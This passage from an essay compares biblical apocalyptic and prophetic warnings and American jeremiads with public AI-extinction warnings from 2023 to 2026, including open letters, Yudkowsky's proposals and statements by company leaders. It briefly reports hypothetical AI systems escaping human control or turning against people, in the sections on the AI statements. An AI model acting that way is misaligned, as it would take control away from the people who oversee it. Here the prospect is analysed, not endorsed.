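After this the predictions fail. The angel foretells another Egyptian war, in which the king of the north conquers Egypt and then dies encamped between the sea and Jerusalem. USCCB's *Daniel, Chapter 11* notes that no such war took place and that Antiochus died in Persia. The account of the distant past is also weak. The angel mentions four more Persian kings, but there were more than four, and the two commentaries disagree about who the fourth was. Most scholars date the visions to the mid-160s because a writer of those years would know the recent wars best and the Persian period least, and could only guess how Antiochus would die. Some conservative Christians still accept a sixth-century Daniel and apply the last verses to a ruler who has yet to appear. On either view, the angel describes a fixed future.

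Telling history this way made the angel more believable, since readers who recognised 150 years of correct predictions had reason to trust the next one. It also made the past look predetermined. The kings of those years had plotted and fought as if the result depended on them, but in the angel's account it was already decided. Two of them lie to each other across a table and gain nothing, "because the appointed end is not yet". Antiochus will prosper only until God's wrath is finished, "for what is determined must take place".

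A fixed date creates a problem when it passes without the predicted event. When Nineveh survived its forty days, its people could say that their repentance had saved it, but Daniel's readers had no such explanation. In chapter 12 an angel counts 1,290 days from the end of the daily sacrifice, and the next verse blesses those who hold out for 1,335. The USCCB's annotated *Daniel, Chapter 12* suggests that the first date probably passed and the author tried again. This is a guess, and the two numbers might refer to different events, but a missed date in a fixed timetable does invite a new calculation.

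### The womb at nine months

4 Ezra is chapters 3 to 14 of the book that English Bibles call 2 Esdras. Scholars usually date it to the late first century CE, after the Romans destroyed the Second Temple in 70. According to Elledge's *The Evil Within* (2024), they base this date on possible allusions to the emperor Domitian and on the opening, which is set thirty years after Babylon destroyed Jerusalem.

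In the translation in Biblia's *2 Esdras 3:1–14:48*, Ezra begins by complaining that God gave Israel a law but did not take away "their evil heart", so the law could not bear fruit in them. He adds that God then handed Jerusalem to the Babylonians, who were no better. This attacks the kind of bargain Jeremiah described, because a promise to spare people if they stop sinning is useless if they are unable to stop.

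In *2 Esdras 4*, the angel Uriel tells Ezra that God will put things right at the end of the age. Ezra asks how long that will take, and Uriel replies that the souls of the dead righteous once asked the same thing. An archangel told them to wait until their number was complete, because God "has weighed the age in the balance" and has measured and numbered the times. He will not move them "until that measure is fulfilled".

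Ezra then asks whether human sin might be delaying the end. Nobody in Daniel asks so directly whether conduct can change the date. Uriel tells Ezra to ask a pregnant woman whether her womb can hold the child once her nine months are complete. "No, lord, it cannot", Ezra says. The comparison rules out only a delay, since babies can come early, but the archangel's words about the measure rule out an early end too.

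Daniel and 4 Ezra both foretell disaster for the wicked and deliverance for the faithful, so their readers had no reason to want the end prevented. In 4 Ezra, Ezra is afraid that the end will come late, because he sees it as a rescue.

Uriel also shows Ezra a furnace that leaves some smoke behind and a rainstorm that leaves a few drops, to show that most of history is already over. Ezra asks whether he will live to see the end. Uriel says he can tell him something about the signs, but says of Ezra's own life, "I do not know".

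### What the readers could still do

Antiochus was trying to make Jews give up their religion for Greek practices, and those who refused could be put to death, according to the USCCB's introduction to Daniel. The book's readers would have been tempted to compromise if they thought he might reign for decades. Their certainty that God had already fixed his fall only a few years away, and would then raise the dead to "everlasting life" or "everlasting disgrace", gave them a reason to hold out.

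The angel expects some people to act on this. Those who stay loyal to God will "take strong action", and those with insight will teach the many, although some of them will die for it. He blesses those who "have patience and persevere". He says only people with insight will understand what is happening, so understanding the timetable was part of the readers' task.

In 4 Ezra, people must make a moral effort. Uriel calls life a contest that everyone born on earth must fight, and says that the wicked had freedom and misused it. Elledge calls this an "interim ethic", a way for the righteous to keep going until God acts, even though they doubt their ability to do good. Finally, Ezra tells his people to rule over their minds and instruct their hearts so that they may obtain mercy after death.

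These passages show that the writers saw no conflict between a fixed end and strenuous effort. We can't tell from the passages how readers behaved, and a frightened reader may have obeyed the king anyway.

A belief in a fixed end could also lead people to undervalue action that worked. The angel says that when the wise stumble they will be helped, "but only a little". The bishops' annotators think this may refer to the revolt of the Maccabees, a family of Jewish rebels, and say that the writer expected God to deliver his people and had little regard for human efforts. If the annotators are right about the verse, the writer was dismissing the people who went on to defeat the Seleucid troops, recapture Jerusalem, purify the Temple and end the persecution. A reader who took his advice to teach and suffer bravely would not have been passive, but might not have joined the rebels.

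### Threats with an "unless"

The Book of Revelation, a Christian apocalypse from about the same period as 4 Ezra, foretells plagues, the fall of a great city and a last judgment. But it opens with letters from Christ to seven churches in what is now western Turkey, and several are plainly conditional. In USCCB's *Revelation, Chapter 2*, Christ tells the church at Ephesus that he will remove its lampstand, a symbol of the church, "unless you repent". Pergamum must repent or he will come and make war on the offenders there. At Thyatira a false prophetess has had time to repent and has refused, so she will suffer, but her followers will escape if they give up her ways. In chapter 3 he also tells the churches at Sardis and Laodicea to repent.

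In the letter to Smyrna, by contrast, Christ has no complaint against the church, but he tells its members that the devil will throw some of them into prison and that they will suffer for ten days. They can't prevent this by behaving better, but they can decide how to respond. Christ tells them to "remain faithful until death" and promises them "the crown of life".

Later in the book the appeals mostly concern how people will fare in a judgment that is coming anyway. *Apocalyptic and Free Will* (Johnston, 2011) lists many of these verses. One of them, Revelation 18:4, calls God's people to come out of Babylon, the book's name for the doomed city, so that they do not share in its plagues. Nobody suggests that they could save the city. Another, 9:20, reports that the survivors of a plague refused to repent. It is not an appeal, but the report would have little point if they had been unable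 to repent.

Revelation is not deterministic about everything, since the churches could avert the threats against them by repenting. But those threats concern the future of single congregations, and no letter suggests that the last judgment will be cancelled if all seven churches repent. A reader who finds an "unless" in an apocalypse therefore has to check which event it applies to.

### Fixed history, open personal fate

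Johnston quotes Donald Gowan, a historian of ancient Judaism, who says of the apocalyptic writers that "their determinism does not extend to the destiny of the individual". This fits most of the evidence here. On his account, nobody can alter the course of history, but believers can still fall away, so the writers urge them to stay faithful and "come out on the right side when the end comes".

A warning can offer people a chance to prevent a disaster, or only a chance to be saved individually when it comes. Jonah's oracle gave the people of Nineveh a chance to stop the destruction of their city, and when they took it everyone survived, including any who had not repented. Readers of Daniel could hope only to be among the faithful when the end came, and their loyalty did nothing to stop it or to protect anyone who gave in. Both messages call for a change of conduct, and both may use the word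 "repent", but only Jonah's is a prophetic warning. Buber's charge that human choice in apocalyptic is a sham is fair about the course of history but too strong about each person's fate. Individual salvation also requires survivors or a life after death, and a secular forecast that AI will kill everyone includes neither.

In Deuteronomy 30, Moses tells the Israelites to choose life and says they will keep their land if they obey and perish if they do not. In 4 Ezra, the angel Uriel quotes his words, "Choose for yourself life", but applies them to each person's contest with evil, where the reward is life in the world to come. Each person still has a real choice, but the nation's future no longer depends on it.

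Johnston reports that Dalton Baldwin disputed the view that Daniel's history is fixed, arguing that God's actions in the book depend on free human choices. Daniel 4:27 supports him. After telling King Nebuchadnezzar that a dream foretells his downfall, Daniel urges him to stop sinning and show mercy to the oppressed, so that "perhaps" his peace will last longer. This prophetic warning is explicitly conditional, but it concerns one king and comes from the stories in the first half of the book, not from the visions with the timetable. Baldwin also argued that there was no point in encouraging Jews to remain faithful if they could not do otherwise. That is a good reason to think they could choose whether to stay loyal, but it doesn't show that the date in the visions could change.

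Gowan's formula also has exceptions in the other direction, where even a person's own fate seems settled. In Daniel 12, the people who escape are those whose names are "written in the book". In a rule from the Dead Sea Scrolls, which Johnston also quotes, God sets the design of all beings before they exist, and they carry it out "without change". Ancient Jewish writers often combined such statements with a firm belief in free choice. My Jewish Learning's *The Free Will Problem* gives the example of Ben Sira, a teacher of the second century BCE who wrote that God fixes people's characters from birth and that they must not blame him for their sins. Some later thinkers tried to reconcile the two ideas by saying that God foresees what people will choose without making them choose it. Johnston doubts that this helps, because if people can do only what God has foretold, foreknowledge looks very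 much like predestination.

His own church shows how hard it can be to keep believing in a fixed timetable. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of a nineteenth-century American movement that studied Daniel and Revelation for the date of Christ's return. Johnston, who taught at an Adventist seminary, says that they also inherited a strong belief in free will, and that over time they came to believe that human conduct could delay or hasten the return. He quotes a common Adventist saying, "Let's finish the work so the Lord can come", which he says looks like "classical prophecy in an apocalyptic disguise".

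## What the American jeremiad shows

In seventeenth-century Massachusetts, Puritan ministers warned their congregations, as Jeremiah had warned Judah, that God was angry and they must turn back. Scholars call these sermons *jeremiads*. In a jeremiad, the speaker accuses a community of betraying its founding promise, threatens disaster and calls the community back to that promise. It is a kind of prophetic warning, because the hearers can still avert the disaster, but unlike Jonah's warning to Nineveh, it requires that they have broken a promise. The people of Nineveh had no covenant with God and only had to stop doing wrong, while the hearers of a jeremiad must return to something that they or their parents once agreed to.

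### Danforth's errand

In *Errand Into the Wilderness* (1953), the literary historian Perry Miller describes a sermon that John Winthrop preached aboard the *Arbella* to the Puritans he was leading to Massachusetts in 1630. Winthrop told them they had made a covenant with God. They would set up a pure church and a government to protect it, and God would reward them. But if they went after wealth for themselves and their children, God would "surely breake out in wrathe".

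Forty years later, on 11 May 1670, the colony's assembly gathered in Boston for election day and heard Samuel Danforth, the pastor of nearby Roxbury, preach *A Brief Recognition of New-Englands Errand into the Wilderness*. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus asks the crowds who had gone to hear John the Baptist, "What went ye out into the wilderness to see?" Danforth asked the colonists the same question.

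He began with the founding promise, reminding his listeners that they had left their country and crossed the ocean for the liberty to worship God without human additions. In the early days they had listened eagerly to sermons and gone over them at home with their children and servants.

Then he described how the churches had fallen away. A "careless, remiss, flat, dry, cold, dead frame of spirit" had crept over them. People still prayed and took the sacraments, but out of habit, with their hearts on other things. Pride, covetousness and drunkenness were breaking in like a flood.

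Finally, Danforth threatened disaster and called the colonists back to God. He said God had sent blight and mildew for seven years, along with droughts, storms, comets and earthquakes. Many of the colony's ministers had died within a short time, and Danforth asked whether God was clearing a way for his wrath. He said it was high time to "repent, and do our first works", and that God would bless them from the day they began.

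Danforth expected his listeners to reply that they were too weak to change, and he spent the last pages of the sermon answering them. He raised six objections on their behalf, including bad harvests, dangerous enemies and a wound that no medicine could heal. He replied to the last that no case is incurable if Christ takes it in hand. Like Ezekiel, he thought he had to argue people out of despair before a warning could do them any good.

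### Miller and the lost audience

Miller heard deep anxiety in these sermons. In 1679 a synod of ministers and lay elders listed the colony's sins under twelve headings, including extravagant dress, sleeping through sermons, lawsuits and overcharging. The eleventh was that people showed no inclination to reform. For decades afterwards, preachers used the list as a handbook and added new sins as they arose.

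Miller suggested that the trouble had a deeper cause than bad behaviour. The founders had hoped to build a model that England would copy. But during the English civil wars of the 1640s, their allies in England came to support religious toleration, and in 1645 thirteen leading ministers wrote to complain that the colony's law banishing Anabaptists was embarrassing them. New England had done what Winthrop asked, but England did not want to copy it. Miller compares the colonists to an actor who walks on stage and finds the theatre dark and empty. Their children blamed themselves because they no longer knew what the errand was for.

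Other historians doubt that the founders had any such plan for England. According to New Oxford Review's *The Intellectual Battle over the Puritan Legacy*, Andrew Delbanco finds that Winthrop's sermon is more about what the settlers were fleeing than what they were pursuing. Danforth's sermon supports the doubters, because he says the settlers came because they could not worship purely at home, and he never mentions a plan to reform England. Miller also looks for meanings the preachers were "not fully conscious" of, and it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong.

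Miller's other claim is easier to apply to modern warnings. He found that the jeremiads are not depressing when read together, and that they work like a ritual. The community laments its sins as "a token payment upon the obligation", then goes on trading, speculating in land and filling the taverns. If Miller is right, a community can hear a conditional warning every year, agree with all of it, and change nothing. But he argues from the sermons, which can't show how the colonists would have behaved without the preaching.

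### Bercovitch and the mission that survives every failure

In *The American Jeremiad* (1978), the literary scholar Sacvan Bercovitch saw confidence in these sermons where Miller had seen doubt. He argued that their God punishes in order to correct, as a father disciplines his own children, so every failed harvest is a sign that New Englanders are still God's chosen people. Danforth's sermon fits this reading well, since he calls the colony's troubles a furnace meant to melt cold hearts and asks what distinguishes New England from all the other colonies in America.

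For Bercovitch, this also limits the criticism. A preacher who condemns the community for abandoning its mission confirms that it has one, and those who accept the sermon are unlikely to ask whether the mission was a good idea. He traced this kind of criticism from the Puritans to modern political dissent. The critic Gerald Graff, in Commonplace's *On The American Jeremiad* (2014), calls the result "a kind of no-fault insurance for the American dream", because the country's readiness to condemn its own wrongs counts as evidence of its goodness, just as its good conduct does.

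Graff resisted this at first. Bercovitch had criticised an Occupy Wall Street protester for saying that the richest one per cent had destroyed the nation and its values, and Graff couldn't see what was wrong with that. He thought such appeals had helped decide the 2012 elections. He later agreed with Bercovitch, reasoning that a swindle is wrong whether or not it is un-American, and that talk of national values distracts people from it. That is a good reason not to rest the whole case on a founding ideal. It doesn't show that critics do harm by appealing to one, and Graff's own example suggests that such appeals can win votes.

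Commonplace's *The American Jeremiad at 35* lists other objections from later scholars, who complained that Bercovitch relied on a narrow set of books, kept to a national frame and, in some readers' view, embraced the idea of American exceptionalism that he was describing.

### Douglass on the Fourth of July

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the best-known Black abolitionist, gave a secular jeremiad in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, the founding promise was the Declaration of Independence, whose signers he praised. The falling away was slavery and the new law that made Northerners help catch people who had fled it. "This Fourth July is yours, not mine", he told his mostly white audience. He warned them that God had thrown down other nations for their crimes. Then he called them back to their own principles and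 argued that the Constitution, properly read, was a "glorious liberty document".

The speech shows the limit Bercovitch described. Douglass has to flatter the founders in order to shame their descendants. He credits George Washington with freeing his slaves before he died, though Washington's will had postponed their freedom until his wife's death. But the form did not make Douglass ask for less. He demanded an immediate end to slavery, as did his fellow abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who thought the Constitution a pact with slavery and publicly burned a copy in 1854. The Bulwark's *How the American Jeremiad Can Restore the American Soul* counts Douglass and Abraham Lincoln among the speakers who used the form, and treats it as a way of enlarging the nation's creed. This speech supports that view at least as well as it supports Bercovitch's suspicion.

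Douglass also told the audience that he did not despair of the country, because "the doom of slavery is certain". He presented the end of slavery as fixed and the fate of the United States as open.

### Tragic and comic frames

In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), the rhetoric scholar Stephen O'Leary sorted talk about the end of the world by its plot. According to a review in *The Long View*, he took the two plots from ancient drama. In a tragic frame, good and evil characters move towards a catastrophe that nobody can stop, and sin leads to revenge. In a comic frame, the characters are foolish or mistaken, and they can reach a happy ending once they understand their error. Danforth's sermon is grim, but it fits mostly in the comic frame. Each frame combines a claim about blame with a claim about fate, and a speaker can mix the frames by treating an opponent as a villain while insisting that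 people can still stop him.

### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, by a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists, is a mixture of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its target was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough.

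In the three-sentence statement, the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build "recursively self-improving AI", meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power".

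The Center's announcement returns to the pledges. It cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Anthropic made these commitments in 2023, when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

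The signatories plainly accuse Anthropic of falling away, and they plainly warn of disaster, drawing on the company's own warnings. They mention loss of control but not extinction. The founding promise is less certain. Danforth believed that the first settlers had meant what they said, but calling a pledge "branding" leaves open whether the company ever meant it.

The call to return is missing, since the signatories don't ask Anthropic to restore the pledge. They address everyone else and want them to reject the company, whereas Danforth had included himself among the backsliders. In this respect the statement is closer to Jeremiah's attack on people's false confidence that the temple would protect them. It is a warning about whom to trust, and readers could act on it by refusing to invest in the company, work there or take its assurances at face value.

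The list of signatories may explain the omission. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI signed, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can all agree that a company's actions don't match its words, but they can't easily tell it what to return to when they disagree about whether AI should slow down.

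### Whose errand was it?

Anthropic (2026) announced and explained the February decision in a long post, *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. In 2023 the company had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other developers would copy its policy and governments would turn parts of it into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

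Miller noticed that "errand" has two meanings, a job done for a superior and a purpose of one's own. The argument about the pledge involves a similar ambiguity. If Anthropic offered to pause mainly as an example to others, the offer lost much of its point when too few followed. If it was promising something about its own conduct, its rivals' behaviour is a poor excuse for dropping the promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. This wording supports the critics, because the safeguards were Anthropic's own. But the company's stated hopes show that it also had an audience in mind from the start, and it told Nolan that it remains true to its vision.

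On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The timing doesn't show that the critics caused the pause, and pausing releases doesn't restore the old pledge, which covered training. Miller would ask whether the pause is a token payment, which depends on how long it lasts and what the company keeps building in the meantime.

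### Does humanity have a promise to return to?

Anthropic had published a pledge, so its critics could quote it. Most extinction warnings address governments or the public, who have never made a comparable pledge about AI. A speaker can appeal to a state's general duty to protect its citizens, or to a scientist's duty not to endanger the public, but neither is a founding promise about this technology. Someone who asks governments to halt the development of superintelligence is asking them, as the king of Nineveh asked his people, to stop what they are doing rather than to return to an earlier vow.

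This makes the warner's task harder in one way. Danforth's hearers already believed in the covenant and its penalties, so he only had to show that they had broken it. Someone warning of extinction has to persuade people that the danger exists. Accusing a company of hypocrisy is easier, because the accuser can quote it, but Graff's point about the swindle applies here. A system that might kill everyone would be just as dangerous if its makers had never promised anyone safety.

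The Puritans also had blighted crops and lost harvests to interpret, and could hope to learn from each one, whereas nobody could learn from extinction. Smaller AI accidents might serve as warnings, as mildew did for Danforth, but only if people accept them as signs of the larger danger, which is usually what they disagree about.

### Warnings that keep the promised future

Bercovitch's criticism applies most directly to people who warn about AI while promising wonders from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects extraordinary benefits in medicine and science and calls halting development both infeasible and undesirable. People who argue this way question how to build AI but remain committed to building it. Their warnings may add to the mission's appeal, since a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful. The Center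 for AI Safety similarly accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The company's share prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of salesmanship, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks.

The criticism has less force against people who want a permanent ban and promise nothing afterwards. Where it does apply, it shows that the speaker has skipped the question of whether to keep the mission, but it doesn't settle the answer. Keeping the mission is sensible if the benefits are real and the risks manageable. A fairer way to use Bercovitch is to ask whether the speaker can name a discovery that would end the mission. Danforth could not have named one, since no failure of the colonists could show that God had been wrong to send them. Amodei offers more than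 the Puritans did, because he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, though outsiders would need to know what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

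## What the public AI warnings say

People who warn about AI can rarely appeal to a broken promise, so they have to spell out what should change and who should change it. Seven texts published between March 2023 and November 2026 show the different ways they have done this. Readers can compare the texts by whether the writers treat the outcome as fixed, whose conduct could alter it, whether they address those people, and whether they would be glad to be wrong.

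### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. By 5 May 2023, 27,565 people had signed it.

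The signatories don't mention extinction in the body of the letter. They ask whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They clearly think there is still a choice, because they list other technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning, and add, "We can do so here." They also name and directly address the people who have to act. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers were not asking anyone to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

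On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a shorter and more frightening warning. Its single sentence, which appears in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The signatories speak of mitigation, which implies that people can reduce the risk, but they don't say who should do it or how. Millen complained that Buber's prophet brings back hardly any instructions, and the same is true here. The statement may have had to be vague to get the signatures, since a demand to halt would have required three of the signatories to stop their companies' main work. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that they wanted to "open up discussion" and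 that people found it difficult to voice such concerns. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the press release that the danger would need global action, and that countries had already cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

### Yudkowsky in *Time*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

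His most alarming sentences, such as "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" and "If we actually do this, we are all going to die", are conditional. He says that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that this would take new scientific insights and perhaps thirty years of work. He also gives the most detailed instructions of any of these writers. He wants governments to stop all large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, shut down the big clusters of specialised chips that companies use to train AI, track every such chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

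Over the next two days, he separated his forecast from his condition in notes on Twitter. He did not think governments would adopt the policy, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." But he added that if enough people decided they didn't want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could carry it out, "and maybe we wouldn't die". Like the speaker in the P(doom) example, he believes a halt would work but doubts that it will happen. His tone had been more resigned in April 2022, when he wrote a post about "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes that post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

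Unlike Jonah, Yudkowsky would be happy to see his prediction fail. He quotes an email from his partner about a child named Nina, who had just lost her first tooth. He writes that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would hold each other and say a miracle had happened, because Nina might live.

### What the book's title leaves out

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title includes an explicit "if", which Jonah's warning did not. A reviewer in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* warns that the title is "neither hyperbole nor metaphor". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that "it" is superintelligence and that "dies" means "probably everyone on the planet literally dies", though the "probably" is his addition.

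Yudkowsky wrote an early version of the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in his notes of March 2023. It began "If anyone anywhere builds a sufficiently powerful AI", qualified this with "under anything remotely like present conditions", and ended with everyone dying. His next sentence was "Here is what we'd have to do to prevent that." The book includes a similar qualification, but its title omits both the qualification and the follow-up sentence.

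The missing words offer a second way to avoid the disaster. People could refuse to build superintelligence, or wait until they understood how to build it safely. Arc Magazine's reviewer reports that the authors think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, and that our more intelligent descendants might find a way to make one. Someone who knew only the title would think they wanted a permanent ban.

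The logic of the title can be written as a product:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction if someone builds it).

This ignores other ways AI might cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares put the second factor close to 1 as long as present methods last. They therefore place all their hope in the first, and want governments to push it as close to zero as possible.

### Nineveh had a king

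The warning is hard to heed because it applies to "anyone". The king of Nineveh could order a whole city to repent, but AI developers work for competing companies in competing countries, and nobody can give them all an order.

Nineveh could probably also have tolerated a few people who ignored the king. In Genesis, Abraham gets God to agree to spare Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, argue that one reckless AI builder is enough to doom everyone, even if everyone else holds back.

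Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups can build superintelligence and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refraining. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With twenty groups, it is about 12 per cent. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. If one company halts, the others might feel less pressure to race, or they might hurry to claim the prize it gave up.

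A developer who believes the threat may keep building, even though "everyone" includes the builder, because they think a rival will go ahead anyway and stopping would save nobody. Yudkowsky says that many researchers reason like this, and that "they all think they might as well keep going". He calls it a *collective action problem*, meaning that each person's reasonable choice adds up to a result that none of them wants. Developers who don't believe the threat see only an opportunity. The outcome therefore depends most on whoever is least afraid, so a warning could persuade nine developers out of ten and barely reduce the danger.

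Yudkowsky admits that his plan would be hopeless if every country had to join voluntarily. He proposes instead that a coalition of nuclear powers enforce the ban on countries that don't join, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. The coalition would in effect take the place of Nineveh's king, but it would rule by force over countries that had never accepted its authority.

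A ban is easier to enforce because the kind of training Yudkowsky wants to stop needs large clusters of chips, which are hard to hide, and only a fairly small number of organisations can do it. But as training methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to get the same result, so he wants the legal limit on computing power to fall over the years. His coalition would have to keep monitoring indefinitely, whereas the Ninevites had a deadline of forty days.

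The precedents that other signatories cite show that governments can limit a technology, but not that they can stop everyone from building it. The pause letter's list of restrained technologies includes editing genes that children inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Restraint generally held after he broke it, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's account a single breach by an AI developer would kill everyone. Hendrycks's example has the same weakness, because countries cooperated to prevent nuclear war after several of them had already built the bomb.

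A disaster can therefore be avertable in principle and still very hard to avert. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he says "there's extraordinary, and then there's impossible". A warning that a city will fall unless a river runs uphill sets an impossible condition, but no law of nature prevents a few governments from agreeing on a ban and enforcing it.

### A ban, or a safety requirement?

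On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that people can develop it "safely and controllably" and strong public support for doing so. The organisers' short introduction lists several dangers, ending with "even potential human extinction".

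The signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are defensible, since the prohibition would begin immediately but could be lifted once people know how to build superintelligence safely. The signatories state this condition openly, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares in their title.

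The statement doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition or how to enforce it. But the organisers say they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This means that people share an opinion, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. This matters for the collective action problem because a researcher who privately favours stopping may speak up once she sees that she isn't alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. However, they can't tell from a list of names what their rivals will do.

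### Two warnings from company leaders

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares the arrival of powerful AI to a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". The dangers he lists include AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to cause mass destruction, and dictators who use it to seize power. He hopes to "jolt people awake", though he admits the attempt may be futile. He thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

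Amodei calls the arrival of the technology inevitable but rejects the belief that doom is. In terms of the product above, he puts the first factor close to 1 and thinks people can reduce the second. Yudkowsky and Soares put the second factor close to 1, if present methods are used, and think people can reduce the first. If Amodei is right, a campaign to prevent superintelligence will fail. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building it with present methods will kill everyone, however careful the builders are.

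Amodei's essay therefore combines a prophetic warning about the disaster with a deterministic claim about the technology. That claim deserves suspicion because it suits a man whose company builds the technology, and because his company's decisions help make it true. He does think people can change the timing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he called for slower development in September.

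In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue that AI should give people more power and leave them in control. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Their admission that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control", quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, goes further than most company statements.

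Altman and Brockman ask every leading lab to make the same commitment, so they are addressing the people whose conduct matters. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

| Text | Is the disaster fixed? | Who could prevent it? | Are they the audience? | Would the writers be glad to be wrong? |
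|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | No | AI labs, or else governments | Yes | Yes: they want "a long AI summer" |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | No, though he expects it | A coalition of nuclear powers | Indirectly, through readers | Yes: it would be "a miracle" |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement, May 2023 | No | Not stated | Nobody in particular | Implied |
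| Yudkowsky and Soares, book, September 2025 | Only if someone builds it | Governments acting together | Indirectly, through readers | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | Whoever could impose a ban | Not clear | Implied |
| Amodei, January 2026 | No, but the technology's arrival is | Companies and governments | Yes | Yes: it "would be great" |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No | The leading labs | Yes | Yes, if people stay in control |

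None of these writers says extinction is inevitable. The last column is the weakest evidence for this, because a writer could express hope for survival while believing the end was fixed. The second and third columns are stronger evidence, because such a writer would have little reason to specify who should shut down which machines.

### A scholarly reading: prophets of the apocalypse

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) see much more apocalypse in such statements. The three, a media scholar, a biblical scholar and a philosopher, argue that prominent people in AI unknowingly imitate the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They use "prophetic memory" to mean patterns from the biblical tradition that speakers reproduce without intending to and that give their words authority. Their "AI prophets" include Altman, Musk, Yudkowsky, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the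 inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that humans will happily merge with machines.

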